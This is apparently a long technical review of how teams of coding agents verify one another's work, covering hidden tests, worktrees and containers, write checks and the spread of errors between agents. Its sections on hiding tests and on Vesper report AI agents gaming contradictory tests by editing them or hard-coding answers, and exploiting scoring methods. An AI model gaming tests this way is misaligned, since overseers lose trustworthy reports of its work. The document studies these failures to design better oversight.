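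The share of false oracles does not exactly predict the number of blocks, as the results for GPT-5.5 show. Where the specification leaves a choice open, the producer's program can differ from the reference, so a test may pass on one program and fail on the other. Two of the blocks came from tests that required the service to accept passwords containing characters that a computer cannot encode. The specification did not cover such passwords, but the reference accepted them, so these tests did not count as false.

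Invalid tests did less damage because the producer could dispute a counterexample. In one room-booking run, the producer correctly explained that the tests had failed because the software called them without inputs, and it did not change its code. No invalid test led a producer to make a correct program incorrect. A weaker producer might have been more likely to change correct code. Sion and April recommend showing a person which tests the producer disputes and why, instead of only a verdict to block.

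The experiment could not measure the main benefit of a release rule, which is stopping faulty programs, because there were none to stop.

### What the test writer needs to know

False oracles, or tests that expect the wrong result, are probably more common when the verifier has to guess what the program should do. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) gave two verifiers a short description of a function but not its code. One also received the function's full list of rules, while the other was instead told to test invalid inputs and edge cases. The verifier without the rules rejected 33% of correct programs, and the verifier with the rules rejected none.

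Verifiers also needed the rules to find most of the faults. In a separate comparison on 30 faulty programs, a verifier that planned its tests without the rules detected 2 faults. It detected 27 with the rules in an ordinary paragraph, and 30 when it had them as a checklist and wrote one test per rule. Doubling the number of tests without supplying the rules barely helped.

These gains are probably larger than a verifier would achieve in Sion and April's procedure. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, the model that wrote the code saw only the short description, so the verifier with the rules knew requirements that the first model had not been given. When both models have the same specification, the verifier can contribute only a second reading of it. The rules made no difference on well-specified algorithmic problems.

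Specifications for real projects leave out more than those written for experiments. In October 2026, Qi, Liu and colleagues tested how well agents write tests for eight open-source projects without seeing the code that implements the requirement (*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*). Their benchmark pairs each of 5,086 requirements with a test by the project's developers. The agents received a requirement, the relevant interfaces and the rest of the project, and the researchers then ran the agents' tests on the complete software.

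Codex, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had the most passing tests of any agent, with one for 82.8% of the requirements in the evaluation. But a test can pass without checking much, so Qi and colleagues also counted how many of the agent's tests killed every mutant that the developers' test killed. Only 33.8% did. Lowering the threshold to 95% of those mutants raised the share to 53.9%. The remaining tests either killed fewer than that or did not pass.

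Of the tests that passed but missed mutants, 90% to 99% fell short where the requirement left the setup ambiguous or did not state the expected result. The developers could fill such gaps from their knowledge of the project. The study did not compare these results with those of agents that could see the code, so it doesn't show that hiding the code caused the misses. It does suggest that verifiers will do worse on ordinary requirements than on the precise specifications in Sion and April's experiment.

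Replacing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with GPT-6 Sol cost 4.9 times as much and lowered the share of tests that killed every required mutant by 2.5 percentage points. A clearer specification is probably a better investment than a more expensive model, especially since the verifier's list of open questions shows what to clarify.

### Keeping the tests from the producer

Independent tests lose much of their value if the agent that wrote the code can read or edit them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents exploit such access when the tests contradict the task. For example, a test might require a prime-checking function to report that 7 is not prime. The agents were told to follow the task and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passed must have taken a shortcut. GPT-5 did so on 54% of the repository tasks with two contradictory tests and on 76% of those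 in which the researchers had changed a single expected result.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks. This worked well against models that cheated mainly by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but it could not stop an agent from recognising a test's inputs and returning the expected answer. Read-only access therefore suits tests that guide the producer's work, while tests that decide whether code is released are better hidden.

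Letting an agent stop and report a faulty test also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory repository tasks fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This is another reason to let a producer dispute a counterexample.

More recent models also benefit from seeing tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared agents working through a series of requests in one repository, with and without access to the tests for earlier requests. Seeing those tests raised the results of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points. Part of the benefit came from names and conventions that later work relied on. An orchestrator can recover some of that benefit by giving the producer a complete description of the interface.

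*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes tests and another writes a prompt that must pass them. The prompt writer can read the visible tests but cannot change them. The hidden tests are in separate storage that the prompt writer's container cannot access, and another container runs them after the prompt is finished.

The producer still needs to know what went wrong, and designs differ in how much feedback they provide. AgentCoder returns the error messages from failed tests. Sion and April's counterexamples include the failing input but not the test. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the tester sends written comments and the names of the failing tests. The tester examines a compiled version of the program, which it can run but not easily read. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a hidden suite that returns only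 the name of each test and whether it passed.

More detailed feedback makes a fault easier to fix, but it also makes it easier to write a special case for the reported input. For example, a producer told that a specific retry created two payments could block that one request without fixing the general fault. The verifier can reduce this risk by testing the revised program with new inputs. None of these studies compared forms of feedback, so the best amount of detail is unknown.

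### StatsClaw

*StatsClaw* (Qin and Xu, 2026) extends the separation to three agents for statistical software, where a program can run without errors and still return a plausible but wrong number. A planning agent reads the source material, such as a paper or an existing package, and writes a separate specification for each of the three. The builder learns how the method works and writes the code. The simulator creates artificial data with known properties, without knowing how the code works. The tester receives the expected results and tolerances but not the code.

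In the demonstration, the builder wrote three ways of fitting a probit model, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The simulator generated data using the coefficients −1 and 0.5. The builder did not know these values, so it could not write them into the program. The tester compared one of the methods with an established function in the R programming language and required agreement to within one part in a million. Neither this comparison nor the check against the simulator's coefficients depends on a model's opinion of the code.

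The planner is the weak point. If it misreads a formula, it can put the same error into all three specifications, and the separate agents will then agree on a wrong answer. Qin and Xu require the planner to restate the source material in a document that the user can check before any coding begins. This helps only if the user knows the subject well enough to spot the mistake. In Sion and April's procedure, the verifier avoids this problem by reading the original specification directly.

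Qin and Xu used the system on three of their own packages but did not compare it with a single agent. They say their strongest evidence for separate verification comes from translating an R package into Python. The Python version passed all 34 of its tests, but an audit that the user requested then found six bugs. One bug caused it to return standard errors calculated by a method other than the one selected. The agent that found the bugs was a reviewer with access to every specification and every agent's output, so the case is better evidence that isolated testing needs a broader review afterwards.

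In another package, the tester expected a statistical adjustment to reduce the error by more than 5% and reported that it had no effect. The builder found that the adjustment could not have any effect on the kind of data in the test. The tester was wrong, but the dispute revealed a property of the method that the developers had not considered. A wrong expectation in a test can therefore be useful if someone investigates the disagreement before changing the code.

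### Separate authors for benchmark tests

Benchmark developers face a similar problem, because a test copied from one solution may reject other correct solutions. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (October 2026), Feng, Wu and colleagues described how they built FeatureLoop, a set of 61 programming tasks that unfold in stages. One author wrote the tests from a description of the required behaviour, and another wrote a reference solution from the same description in a separate workspace and session.

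The researchers then used each author's work to check the other's. The tests for a new feature had to fail on the reference solution from the previous stage and pass on the one that added the feature. If a test failed at both stages, its expected result could be wrong or the solution could be faulty. A test that passed at both did not detect the missing feature. For the selected tasks, the researchers also tried the tests on correct alternative solutions and deliberately faulty ones.

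The checks could not reveal an error in the shared description, since both authors would have followed it. Human reviewers therefore examined the requirements and tests, and did so again after four coding models had attempted the tasks. A company could check the tests for a critical feature the same way by commissioning a second implementation, but it would have to pay for the feature twice.

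## Separate working directories for parallel agents

A test result applies only to the files as they were when the test ran. If several agents work in one directory, those files can change during a test run or a review, even when every agent keeps to its role. Workspace isolation gives each agent its own copy of the files. This is mainly meant to stop producers from interfering with one another, but it can also give a reviewer a stable version to inspect.

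### What goes wrong in a shared directory

Suppose two agents are extending a payment service in the same directory, one adding refunds and the other adding currencies. Both read payments.py. The refund agent saves its changes, and the currency agent then saves a version based on the older text, which erases the refund code. Neither agent sees an error, because each had permission to write the file.

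Sharing a directory can also make test results misleading. If the refund agent runs its tests while the currency agent is halfway through renaming a function, the tests fail for a reason unrelated to refunds. The refund agent may then waste time looking for a fault in its own code, or mistakenly try to fix the other agent's unfinished edit. Tests can also pass only because of a change that another agent later reverts.

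A reviewer in a shared working directory might check the retry logic, spend ten minutes on refunds and then approve the service, even though another agent rewrote the retry logic in the meantime. Its approval would then be based on a combination of files that never existed at the same time.

People who run several coding agents often divide the work so that the agents don't touch each other's output. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 participants did this, while one accepted the overlap and resolved the conflicts later.

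Parallel agents can help even when they share a directory. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single Codex agent with a main agent whose helpers all worked in one directory. On randomly drawn tasks, the helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points. The study didn't test separate directories, so it doesn't show how much interference reduced the gain.

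### What worktrees and containers separate

Git stores a project's history as commits, which are snapshots of its files. A branch is a movable name for a commit. Each worktree attached to a repository has its own files, record of the current commit, and list of changes waiting for the next commit. When an agent finishes, it commits to its branch, and someone merges that branch into the main one. If two branches changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict instead of keeping the later version.

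Worktrees take less disk space than full copies because they share the history. According to the Git manual, they also share almost everything else in the repository, including branch names and, by default, the configuration file. An agent in one worktree can therefore move a branch that an agent in another relies on.

A container isolates an agent more, since it has its own file system, processes and network ports. If each container holds its own clone of the repository, an agent's commits and branches stay there until something copies them out. The table compares the options, assuming the containers have separate clones and default network settings.

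| Resource | One directory | Worktrees | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working files | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Branch names and Git configuration | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Network ports | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Databases and outside services | Shared | Shared | Shared, unless each container gets its own |
| Saved approvals in Claude Code | Shared | Shared | Separate, unless the containers share settings |

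Worktrees isolate code but not running software. Suppose the producer has left its copy of a payment service running on port 8080. A reviewer in another worktree sends its tests to that port and gets responses from the producer's copy, not from the version under review.

A shared database can distort results too. A reviewer's test might retry a payment and then count the stored transactions to check for a double charge. If the producer is running its own tests at the same time, a transaction from those tests may look like a second charge. A cleanup script could also delete a real second charge before the reviewer counts it, which would hide the fault.

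Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, in the Claude Code documentation, explains that a new worktree lacks files Git does not track, such as the .env file where many projects keep passwords and database addresses. Claude Code can copy these files into every new worktree, but agents in separate worktrees then use the same database because each copy has the same address.

If a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the approval normally applies in every worktree of the repository. A permission meant for the producer may therefore also cover the reviewer, which undermines any attempt to give the two roles different permissions.

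A worktree alone does not stop an agent from writing elsewhere on the computer. Claude Code adds checks that block edits to the main directory, as well as commands that run there or redirect Git to it. For PowerShell commands, it checks only the working directory. A container that cannot reach the other directories is a firmer boundary.

### Two experiments with different results

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tested worktrees in a system called CAID. A manager agent works out which parts of a project depend on others and assigns "engineer" agents the parts that are ready. Each engineer works in its own worktree, runs the relevant tests and commits its changes. The manager then merges the commit, and the engineer that made it must resolve any conflicts.

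Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, took the opposite approach with a system called STORM. All its agents share one directory, but the system checks each write. Every file has a version number that rises by one when the file changes, and STORM records which version an agent read. It accepts a write only if

version read = current version, for every file the agent has read.

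Suppose the refund agent has read version 3 of payments.py and version 5 of currency.py. Another agent then saves version 6 of currency.py. When the refund agent tries to save payments.py, STORM rejects the write because the new code may depend on outdated currency rules, even though no other agent has changed payments.py. The refund agent receives the current content of payments.py and a list of the outdated files, and can try again. Agents also leave a short comment above each block they change, giving its author and purpose.

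Both teams used Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries with their functions removed and their tests left in place. They also used a version of PaperBench in which agents write code to reproduce research papers and a language model grades it. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Geng and Neubig's study and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the other study. "Instructions" means the agents shared a directory and the manager told them to keep to separate files.

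| Study and measure | One agent | Instructions | Worktrees | Write checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Neubig, Commit0-Lite, average per library | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, Commit0-Lite, average per library | 66.4% | 65.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, Commit0-Lite, share of all tests | 20.7% | 24.0% | 24.6% | 46.2% |
| Geng and Neubig, PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% | Not tested |
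| Liu and colleagues, PaperBench | 68.7% | Not tested | 72.7% | 74.1% |

In the per-library averages, worktrees did 3 points better than instructions in one study and 1.6 points worse in the other. The share of all tests can't be compared with either figure, because a few libraries with thousands of tests dominate it.

Differences this small could be due to chance. In two CAID runs on the minitorch library, the pass rates were 8.7% and 34.3%, depending mainly on whether the manager assigned a crucial file. That gap alone would move a 16-library average by 1.6 points. Geng and Neubig tested the statistical significance of CAID's lead over a single agent, but not of its lead over instructions.

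Two libraries also account for the worktree team's poor results in the second study. A single agent passed all the tests for pyjwt and 99.7% of those for chardet, while the worktree team passed 5.8% and 0.3%. Without these two libraries, the worktree average would be 72.5% and the single-agent average 61.7%. The two failures should still count, because such collapses are a real risk of dividing the work, but the worktree team was not slightly worse on every library.

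The single agents were also stronger in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Across three models, they averaged 65% to 75% on Commit0-Lite, compared with 42% to 53% in Geng and Neubig's experiments. When a single agent already does well, a team has less room to improve on its score, and a failed merge can destroy more working code. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, one agent averaged 75.3%, while a team using worktrees averaged 57.4%.

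The strongest evidence for worktrees over instructions comes from PaperBench, where worktrees scored 7.8 points higher. PaperBench tasks start without existing code, so the manager has to decide how to divide the code into files. Instructions to keep to separate files may be less reliable when those files do not exist yet. Liu and colleagues did not test instructions on PaperBench, so their results neither confirm nor contradict this finding.

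STORM's large lead on Commit0-Lite comes from its explanatory comments as well as its write checks. Without the comments, its average fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, and its share of all tests passed fell from 46.2% to 26.6%, only 2 points above worktrees. The comments told agents what others were doing, which seems to have mattered at least as much as rejecting outdated writes. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM passed more tests overall than a single agent, but its average per library was slightly lower.

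The write checks cover the file-editing tool but cannot prevent an agent from changing a file through the command line. They also reject some harmless edits, such as changes to two unrelated functions in one file.

### Conflicts that surface at the merge

Worktrees postpone interference until the merge. Git can detect that two agents changed the same lines, but not that they made incompatible decisions. Suppose the currency agent changes all stored amounts from euros to cents, while the refund agent writes a new file that expects euros. Git merges the two branches without reporting a conflict because they changed different files. Each agent's tests pass in its own worktree, but the combined service treats 500 cents as 500 euros and refunds a hundred times too much.

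By the time such a problem appears, each agent may have built a lot of code on its own assumption. Liu and colleagues illustrate the delay with jinja, a library for filling in text templates. In the run with worktrees, the manager discovered at the merge that one engineer's changes conflicted with other work on a shared file, and the engineer had to redo the task. In the STORM run, the manager assigned the shared file and a closely related one to the same engineer and scheduled the dependent work around them. This planning avoided the conflict before any write check was needed, and a manager using worktrees could have planned the same way.

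Liu and colleagues also grouped the libraries by how closely their parts depended on one another. Agents in worktrees did better than a single agent where the dependence was low (82.1% against 77.7%) but much worse where it was high (36.3% against 59.5%). The grouping relied partly on overlaps and rejections during the runs, so it is not an independent measure of the libraries. Still, the pattern fits a failure Geng and Neubig describe on a library called simpy. Four engineers with separate files reached 92.1%, but with eight, the manager assigned functions from the same file to several engineers, and the result fell to 44.3%.

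Containers do not prevent incompatible decisions either. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same project. The agents worked in separate containers and could message each other. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate, so avoiding Git conflicts was not enough to make the features work together.

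### When to work one at a time

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested whether agents should reserve code before they start, using 30 pairs of features from CooperBench. The benchmark labelled half the pairs as conflicting and half as clean. Before coding began, a planning model listed the parts of the project that each feature would change. If the lists overlapped, the system made the agents work one after the other. Nikolaev ran each pair three times under each arrangement and counted a run as successful only if both features worked in the combined project.

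| Arrangement | Conflicting pairs | Clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents at once, without reservations | 3 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Advance reservation | 27 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Always one at a time | 27 of 45 | 18 of 45 |

Reservations made a large difference on conflicting pairs and none on clean ones, which suggests that they prevented interference without making the agents better programmers. Over all pairs, they raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, but the size of the benefit is uncertain (95% interval, 10 to 60) because the pairs came from only seven underlying tasks.

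The reservations were also so broad that they removed nearly all the parallel work. The system made the agents take turns in every conflicting pair and in 42 of the 45 clean runs. Nikolaev estimates that a pair took 188 seconds with reservations, 181 seconds when the agents always took turns and 134 seconds when they worked at once. On these tasks, always taking turns without reservations would have been simpler and slightly faster than using them.

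Nikolaev also tried narrower reservations that could grow as the work progressed. These let most clean pairs run in parallel, but the system stopped 46 of 90 runs when an agent tried to edit code outside its reservation. In 45 of those cases, the planner had listed the right file but not the right part of it. Only 5 of 45 clean runs and 15 of 45 conflicting runs succeeded.

A practical rule is to run agents in parallel only when their tasks are clearly separate. Anthropic's *parallel sessions and subagents* similarly recommends putting tasks that touch different files in separate worktrees and handling tasks that share files one after another in a single session. Tasks that touch different files can still conflict, as the euros and cents example shows, so the agents also need to agree on shared formats and interfaces before they start.

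### What file isolation adds to review

The experiments on CAID, STORM and Claim Plane measured how much coding agents interfered with each other, not whether they validated their own work. The scores reflect how much working code the agents completed and combined. None of the three studies planted faults to see whether a reviewer would catch them, or counted how often an agent approved its own faulty work. In CAID, each engineer agent tests its own code before committing, so a team can have separate worktrees and still rely on self-validation.

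Geng and Neubig ran a small comparison of manager review and self-checking on eight libraries. The pass rate was 60.2% when the manager reviewed each round of work and 55.1% when the engineers checked their own. Manager review also took longer, at 3,689 seconds compared with 2,244. This is weak evidence about independent review, because the manager had also planned the work and the agents could run the benchmark's tests.

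What isolation can do for a review is fix the version under inspection and keep the evidence out of the producer's reach. One way to arrange this, combining the tools above, has five steps:

1. The producer commits its work, and the orchestrator records the commit's hash.
2. The orchestrator gives the reviewer that exact commit in a separate worktree or container.
3. The reviewer runs its tests from a directory that the producer cannot write to.
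4. The orchestrator stores the verdict with the hash, also outside the producer's reach.
5. The orchestrator merges only the approved commit and tests the combined version before release.

The hash matters because a branch can change during a review. If the orchestrator asks for a review of the "refunds" branch, the producer can still add a commit to it. L3M ties the approval to a hash, which keeps the approval from applying to later code. Git can create a temporary worktree at a chosen commit without attaching it to any branch, which suits a reviewer that should not add commits of its own.

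The default settings can give the reviewer the wrong version of the code. According to Anthropic, a new Claude Code worktree normally starts from the project's main branch on the remote server. A reviewer working there would not see the producer's unmerged refund code, and might approve the service because the faulty lines are missing. Claude Code can instead start the worktree from the latest commit of a pull request (a proposed change awaiting a merge).

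*AGL-SKILL* (2026) applies the same idea when an agent compares several versions of its work. It instructs the agent to commit each version before scoring it and to record the commit next to the score, so anyone can check which code produced which result. But the evidence is still not independent, because the agent runs the evaluation and writes the record itself.

Separate directories don't automatically protect the tests, because a worktree normally includes its own copy of them. A producer can weaken a test in its copy without affecting any other agent, and merging its work then brings in the weakened test. The reviewer's tests therefore need their own location.

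*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that gives each agent a worktree in which to improve an algorithm and then scores the result. A separate agent session inspects the code and excludes programs that exploit the scoring method instead of solving the problem. More capable models produced these programs more often, so the inspection may become more necessary as models improve. The worktrees prevent agents from overwriting one another's files, but only the inspection guards against misleading scores.

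The last step, testing the combined version, is necessary because the reviewer approved one branch and the merge creates new code. If the producer has to resolve a conflict, as in CAID, it edits the code after the review and can introduce new faults. The merged commit then needs its own tests, and another review if the conflict affected something important such as the retry logic.

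## Limiting what agents pass to one another

Separate worktrees keep agents from overwriting each other's files, but one agent's mistake can still get into another's work through conversations, stored notes and messages. Limits on what agents pass to one another are meant to contain such errors, but they can also block facts that the rest of the team needs.

### How one wrong claim spreads

Suppose the producer's mistaken claim that the app filters out duplicate requests came from an old design document, and the app stopped doing this a year ago. The claim can reach the rest of the team in three ways.

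In some teams, every agent reads the same running conversation. The tester sees another agent's claim about retries beside the user's instructions and real test results, so it may take the claim as part of the specification and write no test for retries. If software later summarises the conversation, an agent that joins afterwards may see the claim without its source.

**Shared memory.** Some teams keep notes that agents can search in later sessions, so the claim, once saved there, can mislead an agent that starts work a month later. Correcting the payment code doesn't correct the note or other notes based on it. Jing and colleagues point out that shared memory makes errors much harder to undo than they are in a system with one agent.

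A direct message reaches fewer agents but may be more persuasive, because it comes from a named agent and sounds certain. If the producer tells the reviewer that the app handles duplicates, the reviewer may repeat this in its report. The orchestrator then sees two agents agree, although only one looked at any evidence.

Closing one channel between agents is not enough if a mistaken claim can reach the reviewer through another. A reviewer that starts in a fresh session, for example, can still find the claim by searching the team's memory.

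### MechMath Agent Team

Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath Agent Team*, describe a system for mathematical research that restricts all three channels. Contamination is a serious risk in mathematics, because one false lemma can invalidate everything built on it. The system has agents that plan proofs, prove lemmas, look for counterexamples and check results. A task passes through it roughly as follows:

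1. The orchestrator enters the task in a ledger, which lists each task's ID, description, owner and status.
2. It starts an agent and gives it a file with only the material for that task. The planning agent, for example, receives the problem and some background.
3. The agent works in its own directory. It can read earlier results that the system makes available, but file permissions prevent it from writing anywhere else.
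4. It submits its result as a structured file, and a program rejects the file if the format is wrong.
5. The orchestrator starts a verifier and gives it the proposition to check.
6. Other agents receive the result only after it passes validation and the orchestrator approves its release.

Only the orchestrator can edit the ledger, and only under fixed conditions. So an agent can't advance a task by announcing that it is nearly finished.

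The agents exchange files instead of conversation, which keeps one agent's abandoned ideas out of another's context. The orchestrator passes these files on without reading them, so it can't distort them by summarising. Structured files make claims easier to find and check, but they can contain a false lemma just as easily as messages can, so the system relies on the validation step to catch wrong claims.

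The system does have a shared memory, but it restricts what enters it. An agent that adds new source material must stop until a person confirms its summary, and other changes need verification before the system saves them. The memory records failed approaches as well as successful ones. In one project, an agent incorrectly simplified an estimate of running time, a mathematician pointed out the mistake, and the agent stored the correct rule for later work. Without shared memory, that correction would not have reached other agents.

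One of the proofs also shows how to pass on a claim that nobody has fully checked. The system translated a proof about sums of three kinds of number into more than 3,500 lines of Lean. The first version hid a large computer calculation inside a broad assumption, and a reviewing agent sent it back. The final version names two outside assumptions, a classical theorem and the result of the calculation, so readers can see which parts Lean did not verify.

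Cao and colleagues report that the system solved 11 problems in two months, several with mathematicians taking part. These results show that a team can complete demanding work under these restrictions. It is unclear how much the isolation helped, because they did not run a version in which the agents shared directories or conversation, and the language models, Lean, the computer algebra and the mathematicians could all have contributed.

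### Yielding to other agents

An agent may adopt a claim because another agent made it, whatever the evidence. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured this in debates, where several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Each debate had five copies of one model, and each agent saw one other agent's answer. The researchers used two measures, both limited to cases where the two agents had disagreed:

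- **Conformity** is the probability that the agent switches to the other agent's previous answer.
- **Obstinacy** is the probability that it repeats its own previous answer.

Across many disagreements between copies of one model, neither side should be right more often. Conformity minus obstinacy should therefore be close to zero if the agents consider only the content. Choi and colleagues compared standard debate prompts, which label each answer as the agent's own or another agent's, with prompts that omit these labels. The table shows conformity minus obstinacy on questions about professional medicine.

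| Model | Gap with labels | Gap without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.082 | −0.067 |

With labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to the other agent's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, it switched in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%. Across five models and four sets of questions, labels made agents more likely to switch in 18 of 20 combinations. But removing the labels did not always produce balance. Llama 3.1 8B went from switching too often to keeping its own answer too often, by about the same amount.

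A team needs its agents to yield when they are wrong, so the researchers also checked which agents had been right. On the medical questions, removing the labels made Qwen2.5-32B agents 64.3% less likely to give up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong answer after seeing a right one. Removing the labels therefore helps overall if the two situations are about equally common.

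These results are compatible with the finding that models are lenient towards their own work. In those experiments a model rated its own finished action without seeing an alternative, whereas in a debate it sees a competing answer and has to respond. An agent that approves its own faulty code when unchallenged could therefore still abandon correct code if another agent objects.

Removing labels is an easy precaution, though Choi and colleagues tested it on fairly small models answering questions with one right answer. Even without labels, the second agent can still see the first agent's argument. A stricter approach is to withhold the first agent's conclusion until the second has reached its own.

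In Song's pilot, the later stages saw the earlier conclusions and merely confirmed them. The verifier wrote detailed, confident justifications even for debatable findings. Song contrasts this with the main part of the same study, in which three analysts examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the solutions to SWE-bench problems. Each analyst saw the raw attempts but not the others' conclusions.

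On one problem, an analyst blamed a faulty test, because even the official solution failed it. Another analyst, unaware of this explanation, found that the model's five attempts were almost identical, which suggested memorisation. The problem appeared to have both faults. Song argues that a single analyst would probably have stopped at the first explanation. This claim is plausible but untested. In a later paper, Song does not rely on the pilot's conclusions.

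### How errors multiply in different team structures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including software repair, and kept the tools, prompts and computing budgets the same. They defined two measures of how errors multiply:

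- **Task-level amplification** is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's failure rate.
- **Trace-level amplification** estimates how much extra work comes from failures of coordination, based on the text that the agents produce during a run.

The task-level figures in the table follow from the average success rates. Kim, Gu and colleagues themselves give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3.

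| Structure | What agents exchange | Tasks solved | Task-level | Trace-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nothing | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Nothing; a program joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Messages with every other agent | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | Results with an orchestrator, which checks them | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
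| Hybrid | Results with an orchestrator and some messages with one another | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed 63% of the time, 1.18 times the single agent's rate of 53%, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The trace-level measure is hard to interpret because independent agents exchange no messages and had no coordination failures in the researchers' own classification of errors. Trace-level amplification also did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66).

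Independent agents overlooked established facts in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most communication channels. These figures support sending results through a checkpoint and limiting other communication between agents. The independent teams had no reviewer, so their results are not evidence against isolating agents.

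A simple model explains why the checkpoint matters. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that each handle a separate part of a task and make an error with probability p. If the errors are independent and any surviving error ruins the result, then

Amplification = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] ÷ p,

which is never more than n. With four agents and a 10% error rate, the team fails 34% of the time, so the amplification is 3.4. If a central reviewer catches half of the errors, each agent's effective error rate falls to 5%, the team fails 19% of the time, and the amplification is about 1.9. A hub that catches nothing leaves it at 3.4.

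That model leaves out agents that copy one another's mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error like an infection. An error initially spreads if

βρ(A) > δ,

where β is the rate at which an agent adopts an error it hears, δ is the rate at which it drops one, and ρ(A) reflects how densely the agents are connected. If each agent hears k others and k others hear it, ρ(A) is simply k. Suppose β is 0.2 and δ is 0.3. In a team of four where everyone hears everyone, k is 3, and the error spreads because 0.6 is more than 0.3. If each agent hears only one other, the error dies out because 0.2 is less than 0.3.

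*From Spark to Fire* reports that errors spread fastest in densely connected teams and in those with a central hub, and more slowly in decentralised ones. An orchestrator that checks results can stop an error before it reaches other agents, while one that only forwards results can spread the error to the whole team. The safety of a centralised team therefore depends on whether its hub checks results, which could explain why this finding seems to contradict the low trace-level figure for such teams.

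### When agents know too little

A serious drawback of limiting communication is that each agent may do its part correctly while the combined result is wrong, because no agent had the information that connected the parts. Heng (2026) tested several versions of this problem in *Global Coherence*, mostly with GPT-6 Sol.

In each of the simplest experiment's 40 tasks, the model had to name the current version of a shared setting from a log of 60 events in which three teams changed, reversed and reapplied it. When Heng hid the last event, which decided the answer, three versions were equally consistent with the rest of the log, so a guess had a one in three chance of being right.

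| Arrangement | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One model, low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| Planner and verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote of five attempts | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| One added sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

More reasoning and more agents could not help, because nothing in the log could reveal the answer. One sentence supplying the missing fact solved every task. This is a reason not to add reviewers to make up for missing information. In a follow-up with 80 new tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the version from before the hidden event in 76 of them, rather than guessing evenly. A reviewer that isn't told that a requirement has changed may likewise keep checking the old one.

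In another experiment, the team did have the facts, but they were divided among its agents. The agents had to match terms across several vocabularies for describing academic conferences. Suppose one vocabulary distinguishes "author" from "author of a paper". One agent matches "author" to "writer" in a second vocabulary, another matches "writer" to "contributor" in a third, and another matches "contributor" back to "author of a paper". Each match is reasonable, but together they merge two terms that the first vocabulary keeps separate.

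An agent that saw all the vocabularies left no such conflicts in 40 tasks. When separate agents each saw only one pair, 9 of the 40 combined results contained a conflict. Rechecking each pair found none of these conflicts, but checking the whole network found all nine. Every agent involved in a conflict then dropped its own match, so the team removed 47 matches to fix nine conflicts, and its average F1 fell from 79.6% to 77.4%.

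Giving everyone the missing information does not always solve the problem, and a limit on the whole team also needs to be enforced. In a third experiment, each team was allowed to run 20 commands in total. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using between 57 and 72 commands. Teams that could see a live count still exceeded it in four of five runs. Teams stayed within the limit when software refused the 21st command, or when the planner's colleagues had fixed quotas of 14 commands for the producer and 6 for the verifier.

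These experiments are small, and Heng designed the tasks to include the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary work. But they rule out a simple policy of sharing as little as possible.

### What should cross a boundary

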